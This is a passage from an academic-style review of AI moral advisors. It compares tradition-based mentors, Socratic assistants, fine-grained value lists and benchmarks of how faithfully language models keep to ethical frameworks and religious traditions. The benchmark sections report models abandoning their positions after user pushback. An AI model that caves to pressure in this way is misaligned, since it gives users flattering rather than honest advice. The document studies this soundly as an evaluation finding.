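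A tool that only makes users consistent with their existing values takes no moral position, so it avoids some of these problems. Volkman and Gabriels grant that it would help people who have decent values but act on them badly. They doubt that it would improve anyone much beyond that, and they argue that consistency isn't always good. For example, someone who kills in self-defence breaks the rule against killing, and Rosa Parks broke the law when she kept her seat on the bus. If designers build in a moral view, users who don't share it can only obey the machine or carry on as before. If the tool has several mentors, each argues for a definite view but none decides for the user.

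In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) worry that users may feel their moral work is done once they have entered their values, and note that people tend to think their own values superior anyway. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that critical judgement needs the kind of resistance that good friends and teachers provide. Landes and colleagues expect iSAGE, the model that infers a user's values from her own records, to make people reflect, whereas Richter fears that it would mainly affirm what they already prefer.

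### The Socratic assistant

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a different remedy, an assistant that asks questions and has no moral position. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops it under the name SocrAI. The user first says what she thinks she should do. The assistant then checks her facts, asks what she means by her words, looks for faults in her reasoning and tells her how the main ethical theories treat the issue. If the woman says that she owes it to her father to move home, the assistant might ask what she means by owing and whether her brother owes him the same, but it would never tell her that children must look after their parents.

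Lara's reason is autonomy. If a designer steers the woman towards certain values, the values she ends up with are not really hers. He also thinks people find it easier to give up a belief because it rests on a mistake than because it conflicts with what somebody else considers the one true theory. His assistant is neutral only about substantive values. It openly favours evidence, clear concepts, valid argument and the ability to imagine how other people feel.

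Landes and colleagues defend the Socratic design by distinguishing deference from inspiration. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you defer to them, but if they point at the window, you learn the same fact by seeing it for yourself. Landes and colleagues want moral advisors to help people see for themselves, and they think an assistant that asks questions does this best.

Volkman and Gabriels like the direction of Lara and Deckers' proposal but think it leaves out most of Socrates, who had views of his own and argued for them. They quote the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who held that a moral theory which any clever adolescent could apply must be inadequate. A user could satisfy every test of logic and evidence and still care about the wrong things. The distinction between deference and inspiration doesn't rule out mentors with opinions either, because a Stoic who gives reasons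 also helps users see for themselves. The famous names are the greater danger, because some users will defer to a machine called Confucius as they never would to a list of questions.

### MacIntyre's fragments

Volkman and Gabriels argue from the way people learn morality. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a deeper reason for keeping traditions whole, based on what moral words mean. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines that a catastrophe destroys the natural sciences and later generations try to piece them together from half-burnt books. They talk about mass and specific gravity but have lost the theories and experiments that gave these terms their meaning, so nobody can settle a dispute. MacIntyre thinks modern moral language is in the same condition, with words like "duty" and "virtue" surviving from systems of thought that most speakers no longer hold.

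One of MacIntyre's examples is taboo. When Captain Cook's sailors asked Polynesians why men and women could not eat together, they were told only that it was taboo. MacIntyre suggests that the rules had once made sense as part of a body of belief, most of which had since been lost. About forty years later, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii, with remarkably little trouble by MacIntyre's account. A purity score could rate those Hawaiians on the same scale as the Brahmins who thought a son should not cut his hair after his father's death. On MacIntyre's view, the score would measure how strongly each group felt about its rule but omit whatever made the rule intelligible or mistaken.

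*Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) extends the argument from words to standards of reasoning. MacIntyre compares how Aristotle, Aquinas, Hume and others understood justice, and finds that each understanding comes with its own account of what counts as a good reason for acting. He argues that there is no neutral standpoint for choosing between them, and that liberalism, which was supposed to provide one, became another tradition. He denies that this makes all traditions equally good. Members of a tradition may run into problems they cannot solve by their own standards, then find that a rival tradition solves those problems and explains why they got stuck.

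A reader can accept much of this and still think that MacIntyre exaggerates. The woman and her brother share no moral theory, yet each understands the other's complaint about who does the driving. MacIntyre could answer that they understand each other only until they divide the house, when she appeals to equality, her brother appeals to what he has contributed, and neither has an argument that the other must accept. Researchers can formally test the separate question of whether a set of weights could reproduce a tradition's verdicts.

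### What a tradition adds to advice

In the weighted scheme, the recommendation depended on whether paying a carer honours a father or fails him, and the scheme provided no way to settle that. Jewish law discusses a very similar case. Maimonides, in his twelfth-century code, says that a child whose parent has lost their mind should try to bear with the parent, but if this becomes impossible may leave and instruct others to provide proper care. His critic Abraham ben David of Posquières objected, asking whom the child would instruct to watch over the parent. The woman's father is frail, not deranged, so a rabbi would have to argue about whether the ruling applies to him. She would still have a precedent with conditions attached and a serious objection to it, and a rating of −1 or +1 provides neither.

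Traditions also teach through exemplars. Confucians tell stories about Shun, who kept serving his father even after his father tried to kill him. The woman can ask what Shun would have done in her place and decide that he went too far, which nobody can do with a number like 0.4 for benevolence.

A tradition also gives an advisor grounds for disagreeing with the user. In one case from *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), a Catholic makes medical decisions for a father dying of cancer, and the siblings favour assisted death. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told that the user was a practising Catholic, replied that the Church cannot approve of assisted death, but that refusing it need not mean leaving the father in agony. It recommended palliative care and a priest. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it answered that the father's own choice would carry great weight.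 Its score for faithfulness to the user's tradition, on a scale from −1 to +1, fell from +1 to −1.

### How well models keep to a framework

*MoReBench* (2025) tests whether language models can reason within a given ethical theory. Its researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy and set aside 150 dilemmas for this, 30 for each of five theories. For each dilemma, an expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid, reasoning only from the assigned theory, and weighted each item by importance from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed the list. A language model then used it to grade answers from 14 models, with 100 as the score for a perfect answer.

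The table gives each theory's average and a description adapted from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same five theories.

| Theory | What it asks about an action | Average score of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Is it permissible in itself, whatever its consequences? | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Do its consequences maximize overall benefit? | 76.0 |
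| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Does it reflect character traits that help people flourish? | 73.5 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Could one defend it to every person affected? | 73.1 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Does it follow rules that benefit everyone enough, compared with not cooperating? | 68.8 |

The models were competent at all five theories and weakest on the least-known one. The researchers suspect that the models did best on Kant and Bentham partly because academics have written so much about them. If so, models will probably do worse on a tradition with a small literature. The ranking of the models is less informative. GPT-5 came first with 79.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 last with 64.2, but Claude's answers were much shorter, and a longer answer has more chances to include what the expert wanted. When the researchers adjusted for length, Claude Sonnet 4 came first. The models date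 from 2025 and have had several successors. None of the five theories is a religion or comes from outside the West, so the scores do not show how well any model would represent a Confucian's views.

Kadous and colleagues tested newer models on religious traditions. They used 555 dilemmas from eight modules, seven religious and one based on Western philosophy. Five models answered each dilemma and then answered again after the user pushed for a different reply. Two language models, one of which was also among the five tested, scored the results. The models received no information about the user's faith in one condition, one line stating that the user practised the tradition in another, and a one-page guide based on the tradition's sources in a third.

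When the models had no information about the tradition, the best-served and worst-served traditions were 0.55 apart after the pushback, and two traditions averaged below zero. Adding the single line narrowed the gap to 0.31 and raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point. But it mostly improved the first answer, and the models still abandoned their positions after the pushback. The guide narrowed the gap to 0.23 and helped the models maintain their positions. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the judges also read the guide, so the models had in effect seen some of the marking scheme.

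Without information about the user, the models treated religious rulings as options and guilt as something to relieve, which Kadous and colleagues call a secular therapeutic default. The low scores are not exactly a failure, since a model cannot know that an anonymous user is Muslim, but the default does support MacIntyre's suspicion that neutral advice has a standpoint of its own. Advocates of tradition also disagree about how a model should respond when a user argues back. The benchmark counts giving way as a fault, whereas Volkman and Gabriels want users to be able to challenge the advice and sometimes be right.

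Some developers have built whole products around one tradition. Magisterium AI, for example, answers questions from the documents of the Catholic Church. Few tests of such products have been published. The closest useful one, *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), compared two systems adapted for Islamic use, Ansari AI and Fanar, with the general model GPT-4o on 50 prompts. GPT-4o scored highest, at 3.90 out of 5, followed by Ansari AI at 3.79 and Fanar at 3.04. But in side-by-side comparisons of four aspects of the writing, Ansari AI won 116 of 200 verdicts. AI agents did the scoring, and they judged Islamic content rather than advice to someone making a decision. These results show no clear advantage for specialized systems, and a general model with a good page of instructions may be nearly as faithful.

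### Whose traditions, and whose version

Any list of traditions leaves some out. *MoReBench* and FaithfulBench both omit Confucianism, and FaithfulBench includes three branches of Christianity but no Hinduism. Volkman and Gabriels would reply that they are describing an open library rather than a fixed panel, so the list never has to be final. The FaithfulBench software similarly lets people who know a tradition add a folder with its dilemmas and guide without changing anything else. An open list works well for users looking for a mentor, but it does not help a designer whose screen has room for only four answers. Communities without scholars or money to spare will also be slow to write their folders.

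Every tradition also contains disagreements, and someone has to choose a version. FaithfulBench takes its Buddhism from the *Dhammapada* and its Judaism from an eighteenth-century ethical treatise, and many Buddhists and Jews would have chosen other texts. For Protestantism, the researchers checked the same everyday pastoral questions against the sources of seven Protestant traditions and found identical practical advice on 78 per cent of them. They kept only questions on which the traditions agreed, and reviewers removed two more that divide mainline and evangelical churches. This avoids misrepresenting any of the traditions, but it omits the questions on which a Protestant is most likely to want help.

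Volkman and Gabriels would allow rival mentors from the same tradition. MacIntyre would go further. He regards a tradition as a long argument about what its goods are, so a mentor that hid the argument would teach the tradition badly. A Jewish mentor should therefore give the woman both Maimonides's view and his critic's.

### Caricature

The model may also reduce a tradition to a caricature, such as a Kantian who recites the categorical imperative or a Confucian who talks about harmony. In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) treats a related failure, tradition-flattening, as a fault in its own right. A model flattens traditions when it gives Baptist advice to a Catholic or blends several views of the Eucharist into a vague consensus.

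Training can make the voices more alike. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and had a small Google model argue each one from five ethical frameworks. The model judged its own arguments in pairs, and the researchers rewarded it for the winning ones. It came to use "must" and "should" much more often whichever framework it was arguing from, and 86 per cent of the stylistic features that changed reliably moved in the same direction under all five. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in the Kantian arguments, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. This does not show that the Kantian reasoning got worse, and the researchers were rewarding good argument rather than fidelity to Kant. Still, a developer who trains several mentors for general persuasiveness should expect them to sound more alike.

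Volkman and Gabriels measure success by how clearly and cogently a person takes part in moral argument, but the same experiment raises a doubt about this measure. After training, the order of the options changed the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas less than half as often, yet its accuracy at finding the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. Arguing better and judging better are evidently different skills, though people may differ from a small language model in this respect.

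The best reply to the charge of caricature is that experts in a tradition can detect it. A Catholic theologian can say what is wrong with a Catholic answer and correct the instructions, as expert reviewers did for three of the eight FaithfulBench modules. It is much less clear who could detect a caricature of a value such as benevolence. Better instructions also seem to help. When Chao gave 14 models rules about doctrine, sources and when to refer someone to a human, every model improved on his test of Christian guidance.

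### Users with no tradition, or with two

Many people don't belong to a tradition, but Volkman and Gabriels don't require them to. Anyone can read Epictetus, find him right about anger and wrong about grief, and benefit from reading him. MacIntyre's position is harder to reconcile with such a user, because a person who samples traditions this way may collect the very fragments he complains about. He thinks an outsider can learn a second tradition from within, much like a language, but that takes years, which is too long for the woman deciding on a job offer.

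Other users have ties to two traditions. One of Chao's examples is a person whose Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as an infant was real. This person needs a comparison, and Chao found that asking models to compare perspectives helped with such disputes between churches. Comparing perspectives could do harm when the question was about a core belief such as the Trinity, or when the user was in danger. Someone who feels unsafe with her husband, and whose church tells her to submit to him, should first hear how to get safe.

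If the mentors disagree about the woman's father, she has no weights to settle the question. Volkman and Gabriels accept that the conversation may end without an answer, and they say a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. She might reasonably object to this, since she already found the question hard.

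## The case for finer values and for pairing values with ethical theories

The woman might find her question easier if the advisor described more exactly what was at stake. Benevolence covers both her father's falls and her brother's lost weekends, and she can't tell from a high score on it which should matter more. Some researchers respond by replacing the five to nineteen broad dimensions with fine-grained values, anywhere from dozens to thousands of them, drawn from actual situations or arguments. Others keep a short list such as Schwartz's and pair it with an ethical theory, which supplies the reasoning that a list lacks.

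### Values, rights and duties for each situation

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a new list for each situation of the relevant values (goods or ideals that people pursue), rights (claims that people have against others) and duties (obligations that hold whether or not one wants to fulfil them). If someone is considering lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The woman's list might include her father's dignity, her right to choose where she lives and a duty to care for ageing parents. Schwartz's circle contains only goals, so it has no separate place for the right or for the duty, which can bind even someone who gives it a low score.

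Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the demo of Delphi, an earlier system that gave moral verdicts. They kept 31,000 and used GPT-4 to generate about 218,000 values, rights and duties for them, each with an explanation and a label for whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either. These include about 4,200 different values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. The researchers then trained a smaller open model, Kaleido, to do the same job. For a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 items, drops those it rates as irrelevant and removes near-duplicates, which leaves about eight.

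The lists change with small changes in the facts. If Leticia kisses Marco, Kaleido rates affection and consent as relevant and health as hardly relevant. If Marco is ill, health becomes relevant and counts against the kiss. If he does not agree to the kiss, consent counts against it. Leticia's Schwartz profile would be the same in all three cases.

Kaleido can also give a verdict, using the weighted sum described earlier with its own relevance scores as the weights. A user can set any item's weight to zero. The relevance scores are the weakest part of the system. The researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 items and compared Kaleido's score for each item with the share of people who found it relevant. The correlation was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. An advisor could therefore trust Kaleido's lists of items more than its verdicts.

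The lists did well in tests. In a sample of the GPT-4 data, all three raters approved 91 per cent of the items, and raters suggested a missing item only 0.35 per cent of the time. The second figure may overstate how complete the lists are, because people who have just read a plausible list may not try hard to extend it. Sorensen and colleagues recruited another 613 annotators, including people from marginalized groups, and found no significant differences between groups, but all of these annotators lived in the United States. Some items are also odd, such as the "duty to express displeasure" that Kaleido listed for a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut him off.

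### Values as what a person attends to

A longer list of values may still consist of vague words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that two people can both claim to value honesty and mean different things by it. They adapt a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants one that is open and quiet enough for them to feel close. Only the desire for quiet expresses a value, because she cherishes that closeness.

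To make such criteria usable, they write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what a person attends to. Honesty then divides into several cards, because one person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misread her, and a third to whether her words feel true to who she is. The woman's card might list moments when her father can still decide things for himself, and signs that her brother is too tired to ask for help. She could say at once whether the card was right, and an advisor could check a draft answer against it.

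Few people describe their values in this form unprompted, so GPT-4 interviews them. If someone offers a slogan, it asks about a choice they made and what they paid attention to at the time. In a trial with 500 Americans, 97 per cent ended up with a card, including some who began with "Abortion is murder".

The researchers then connect the cards. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first may clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. When a majority agree, the researchers add a link between the two values. They rank the values in the resulting "moral graph" with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so a value ranks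 higher if it improves on values that themselves improved on others. The idea resembles MacIntyre's account of how one tradition can defeat a rival by solving its problems, applied to a single choice. Unlike a weight, it also gives a reason for preferring one value to another.

Participants chose among three questions, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The graph had 85 values and 100 links. When participants saw the position of their own value, 89 per cent thought it fair. "Informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in the ranking as more people took part, although it slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

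This agreement is hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. A stricter test would also show people a story about the opposite change and check whether they found it convincing too. Participants endorsed cards from other questions as often as cards from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time), which the researchers take as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. But if a card from the abortion question applies equally well to a boy's homework, it may be less specific than the theory requires.

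### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also collect fine-grained values from the advice a model already gives. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in *Values in the Wild*. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude models then identified the considerations that seemed to guide each reply. The researchers grouped the resulting 3,307 different values at three levels, with five families at the top: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

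Each of Schwartz's values seems to have an equivalent in this hierarchy, so the finer list adds distinctions that his list merges rather than a part of morality that he had missed. Autonomy, for example, appears in medicine as a patient's autonomy, in teaching as something a learner develops, and at work as a team's freedom to perform well. The woman's question involves her own autonomy and that of a father who has fallen twice, and Schwartz's list would put both under self-direction.

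Context strongly affected which values appeared. When users asked for relationship advice, Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" much more often than chance would predict. Filial piety was among the rare values. Three-quarters of all the values occurred less than 0.04 per cent of the time. How often a chatbot expresses a value is a poor guide to that value's moral importance. An advisor that chose values by frequency would probably tell the woman about boundaries without mentioning what a daughter owes her father.

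Much of the list is also irrelevant to moral advice. The five most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, most of which describe good service. Huang and colleagues point out that Claude may have been inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies. In a check, human reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of the values Claude identified, but this only tested whether the labels fitted the conversations, so Claude could still have overlooked other values.

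### Sixty values from an advice forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a finer list improves a model's moral judgements, which none of these projects did. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and might have memorized the verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept only those it no longer recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgement consists of a verdict on whether the person's behaviour was acceptable and a reason for that verdict.

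The researchers put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, and measured the difference:

gap = | share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |

If 60 per cent of commenters found something acceptable and a model did so in 95 per cent of its answers, the gap was 35 points. The best single model, OpenAI's o1, had an average gap of 23 points, and a panel that combined the models had 22. The models did well when people agreed, but when people were divided, the models tended to keep giving the same answer, usually "acceptable".

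These figures can be compared with those of a program that calls every action acceptable exactly half the time. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly from those that split commenters in half to those on which they all agreed, the program's average gap would be about 25 points. That is smaller than the gap for seven of the ten models, even though the program would be useless as an advisor.

The researchers then used Kaleido to extract values from the reasons. It produced 3,783 expressions, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers grouped by computer and edited by hand into 60 values. The table lists the ten most common values for models and for people.

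| Value | Share of model mentions (%) | Share of human mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3 | 5.5 |
| Care | 12.7 | 3.9 |
| Well-being | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Respect | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Compassion | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Harmony | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Honesty | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Justice | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Responsibility | 3.2 | Outside the top ten |
| Freedom | Outside the top ten | 2.1 |
| Total for the top ten | 81.6 | 35.2 |

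Models and people share nine of their ten most common values, but the models rely on them far more heavily. Autonomy alone makes up more than a fifth of the values the models mention. Part of the difference may arise because thousands of commenters will vary more than ten models given the same request for a concise explanation. Russo and colleagues also measured variety within each dilemma, on a scale from 0 (every mention is of the same value) to 1 (all values are equally common). People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, a smaller difference than the totals suggest.

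Even a list of sixty values has gaps. It includes parental responsibility, child welfare and marital respect, but not what grown children owe their parents, so the woman's sense of duty would presumably come under family or responsibility.

### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To make the models' answers more varied, Russo and colleagues gave them value profiles based on the human reasons. They call the method Dynamic Moral Profiling. First they calculated each value's share of all mentions in the dataset. Then they estimated its share within each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for sets of proportions that add up to 1. It pulls each topic towards the overall shares, with a strength that the researchers set at 10. In the standard calculation, this works as if each topic had ten extra mentions, divided according to the overall shares:

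estimated share = (mentions of the value in the topic + 10 × its overall share) / (all mentions in the topic + 10)

Suppose the value "family" accounts for 2 per cent of mentions overall but 300 of the 1,000 mentions in one topic. Its estimated share in that topic is 300.2/1,010, or 29.7 per cent. With this much data, the estimate depends almost entirely on the topic's own reasons.

For each dilemma, the researchers drew one profile from its topic for every human judgement. A profile might consist of three values with weights that add up to 1, such as family 0.5, responsibility 0.3 and respect 0.2 for the woman's question. Another profile for the same question might put self-actualization first. The model received one profile at a time and had to judge by that profile alone, so its answers could vary as people's do.

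The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the dilemmas that divided people most. The ten most common values accounted for 51.3 per cent of the models' mentions, down from 81.6 per cent.

Russo and colleagues also tried profiles built on five moral foundations plus liberty. In one version, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to a foundation. In the other, they used a dictionary of more than 3,000 scored words to measure how strongly each foundation featured in the reasons. Neither version improved on the existing methods. The researchers conclude that specific values guide a model better than broad categories do.

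However, Russo and colleagues built the profiles from commenters' reasons about the same dilemmas used in the test, and they do not report setting any dilemmas aside. This gives the method some advantage over the panel, which had no information from the commenters. The advantage is limited because each profile describes a whole topic, and the reasons for any one dilemma are probably a small part of it. But reasons can reveal verdicts, since a commenter who defends someone may be more likely to mention privacy or autonomy, while one who condemns them may mention consideration. If the forum usually takes one side on a topic, the profile could pass that tendency on to the model. Estimating the profiles from half the dilemmas and testing them on the other half would show how much this matters, and testing them on a different community would be better still.

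The comparison with moral foundations is fairer, because those profiles drew on the same reasons and had a similar advantage. Still, a profile of 60 numbers can capture more of a forum's habits than a profile of six. Many of the 60 values, such as punctuality and convenience, also don't obviously fit any of the foundations. The result is good evidence that values drawn from this forum predict its judgements better than the foundations do. It doesn't show that they would do better than Schwartz's values, which the researchers did not test, or work as well elsewhere.

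The fall from 31 points to 5 is also less remarkable than it seems. A program that answered "acceptable" half the time would also score about 5 on the most divided dilemmas, so a model could reach that score just by becoming less predictable. The overall figure of 8 is more convincing, because random answers would do very badly on dilemmas where people agree.

Even a perfect match would reproduce the opinions of one forum, whose majority may be wrong. Someone who asks for advice once would also see only one of the varied answers. Russo and colleagues suggest combining several perspectives in a single reply, which resembles the design with a passage for each value.

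### Adding an ethical theory to a value list

A list of values, however specific, does not explain how to reason from them to a decision. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) therefore combine a value list with an ethical theory in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They argue that values without a theory are too abstract to guide a model, and that a theory without values is too rigid. They used four value systems: moral foundations, Schwartz's values, Geert Hofstede's dimensions for comparing national cultures, and Milton Rokeach's survey of 18 life goals and 18 ways of behaving. They paired each system with each of eight theories, including deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics, for a total of 32 pairs. Care ethics, which draws on Gilligan's work, bases moral decisions on empathy, relationships and responsibility for particular people.

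The model first reasons as if it held the values on the list and chooses an answer. It then reasons as if it held the theory and decides whether to keep that answer. With the best pair, the model would answer the woman's question by going through Schwartz's ten values, reaching a view and then checking whether her relationships with her father and brother call for a different one.

The researchers tested all 32 pairs on two models and four datasets. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.73 per cent, followed by moral foundations with deontology at 62.33. The standard deviations across models and datasets were 6.18 and 7.39 points respectively, so a lead of 0.4 points is no reason to prefer Schwartz's values to moral foundations.

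Only the winning pair went on to the main test, which used 12 open models of between 3 and 123 billion parameters. The baseline was a prompt that asked for an answer without reasoning. Compared with that baseline, asking the model to reason first raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and asking it to reason with Schwartz and care ethics raised it by 3.7. Almost all of the pair's gain could therefore come from reasoning of any kind. A prompt with no value list or theory, which told the model to break the situation down into fundamental truths and reason from those, raised accuracy by 7.3 points. That figure needs caution because the version of this prompt in the paper's appendix includes a slot for the correct answer. Chakraborty and colleagues say the models had to work out the answer themselves in these tests, so the appendix may show the version they later used for training.

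The pair's average combines very different results across datasets. On UniMoral, a collection of moral scenarios with people's choices, the pair did better than plain reasoning for 10 of the 12 models. On a dataset about rule-based duties, it did worse for 8 of the 12. Care ethics may be a poor guide to questions about rules. If so, an advisor that always used the pair with the best average would use the wrong theory for some questions.

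Chakraborty and colleagues never tested values and theories separately, because they regard the two as inseparable. Their results therefore cannot show whether the list of values, the theory or the combination helped. Finding out would require some prompts with only Schwartz's values and others with only care ethics. The model also received just one sentence about each theory, far less than the texts and precedents that Volkman and Gabriels want their mentors to learn from.

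Accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels, which are not moral truths. In one UniMoral case, a doctor has one organ and two patients, a child with a high chance of survival and a renowned scientist. The answer labeled correct was to give the organ to the scientist, apparently because the annotator, a retiree who valued knowledge, had chosen that. GPT-4 produced the labels for the situations from *Value Kaleidoscope*. A model can score well by predicting the answers of a particular person or another model, which is a different skill from giving the woman good advice.

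### How theories and foundations affect political answers

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested ethical theories and moral foundations separately, although they measured political opinions and not the quality of moral judgement. They gave each of 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral outlook, and told the model that these answers were its own. The outlooks were utilitarianism, deontology and each of the five original moral foundations. The model then took the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

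The table shows how far the models moved between rejecting an outlook and endorsing it. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or towards social authoritarianism. The last column averages the distance each model moved, regardless of direction.

| Outlook | Economic shift | Social shift | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | 3.07 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 | 3.67 |
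| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | 7.92 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | 8.62 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 | 6.16 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 | 7.61 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 | 5.52 |

Every foundation moved the models further than either theory did. The directions match those among Americans, with care and fairness on the left and the binding foundations on the right. The difference remained when the researchers replaced the questionnaires with one sentence saying that the model strongly endorsed or rejected the outlook. The distances were then 3.3 and 4.0 for the theories and between 7.5 and 9.9 for the foundations. This suggests that the difference does not arise only because the MFQ's items are closer to political statements than the historical dilemmas that represented the two theories.

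Deontology may have had little effect because the models hardly used it. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well their stated reasons reflected the assigned outlook, and gave deontology 2.1, utilitarianism 3.3 and care 4.4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a few questionnaire items cannot convey deontology because it consists of many different duties. The shifts for the foundations also exaggerate what an ordinary user would see, since very few people reject care altogether.

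The researchers also compared the theories with human answers. They recruited 100 people and formed groups of 30 who leaned towards or against each theory. Those who favoured utilitarianism were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who leaned against it, and those who favoured deontology differed in the opposite direction, as the models did. The researchers made no such comparison for the foundations.

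A designer who asks a model to speak for a single foundation may therefore get a political outlook as well. Chakraborty and colleagues' prompts list all the foundations together, so opposite shifts might partly cancel out, but nobody has measured this. The risk is greater in an advisor that has a separate passage for each foundation. The woman might ask what respect for authority implies about her father and get an answer that also assumes conservative views on pensions and public care.

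## Do the dimensions capture what people in different cultures value?

The case for value dimensions depends on everyone having a score on each one, whatever their tradition. This is true only if the dimensions mean roughly the same thing across cultures. The dimensions must also cover nearly everything people care about, or an advisor built on them will miss what matters most to some people. Psychologists have tested in dozens of countries whether people share the dimensions, but they have less evidence on whether the lists of dimensions are complete.

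### When two groups' scores can be compared

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. To test for it, statisticians treat each answer as a sum:

answer = baseline + slope × strength of the concern + error

The MFQ-2 measures concern for authority partly by people's agreement with the statement that we all need to learn from our elders. The baseline is the answer of someone with no concern for authority, and the slope is how much the answer rises with each point of concern. Suppose people in two countries care equally about authority, averaging 2 on some underlying scale, and the slope is 1 in both. In the first country the baseline is 1, so the average answer is 3. In the second it is rude to disagree with praise of the elderly, so even people who care nothing for authority answer 2, and the average is 4. A researcher who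 compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country care more about authority.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same statements group together in each country. For example, those about elders, parents and leaders always form one cluster. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, and lets a researcher compare how concern for authority relates to something else, such as churchgoing, in the two countries. Scalar invariance requires equal baselines as well, and a gap between averages indicates a gap in the concern itself only if the questionnaire meets this requirement. The questionnaire in the example has metric but not scalar invariance.

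*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example. Someone who agrees that they are "helpful and not selfish with others" may have an agreeable personality, or may live where *renqing*, a set of Chinese social norms, obliges everyone to be generous. The paper reviews 233 publications on personality, values and beliefs, and no instrument in the review had full scalar invariance across cultures.

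### The moral foundations across countries

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a poor record outside the West. In the most demanding test, students in 27 countries answered a 20-item short form. Sheppard and colleagues report that the five-factor model failed to converge, meaning the software could not find usable estimates. In each of the first nine countries, it estimated a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of factors, which is impossible and usually indicates that a model has more dimensions than the answers support. The short form and the fixed order of the questions may have contributed. But two other questionnaires did better with data from the same survey, so the students were probably not the cause of the problem.

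Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, reached a more favourable conclusion with the same short form. Using data from 30 societies, they found support for at least five kinds of moral concern, although the item slopes differed between Western and other societies. Atari and colleagues object that this analysis pools countries into two groups. A model can fit a large pooled group without fitting each country in it, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

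Studies of single countries mostly support the critics. Atari and colleagues describe a comparison of Iran with the United States in which the questionnaire failed at all three levels, and a study of young Muslims in Pakistan that could not reliably measure the five foundations. The problem also occurs in the West. In Britain, Harper and Rhodes (2021) could not reproduce the five factors and proposed two instead, compassion and traditionalism.

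The MFQ-2 does better. Atari and colleagues found that its six-factor structure fitted the answers from all 19 countries in their main study. They then checked the baselines, of which each foundation has 114, one for each of its six items in each country. By the rule of thumb they used, averages are safe to compare if no more than a quarter of these baselines differ from those in other countries.

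| Foundation | Baselines out of line (%) |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3 |
| Proportionality | 11.4 |
| Authority | 16.7 |
| Equality | 21.9 |
| Loyalty | 24.6 |
| Purity | 39.5 |

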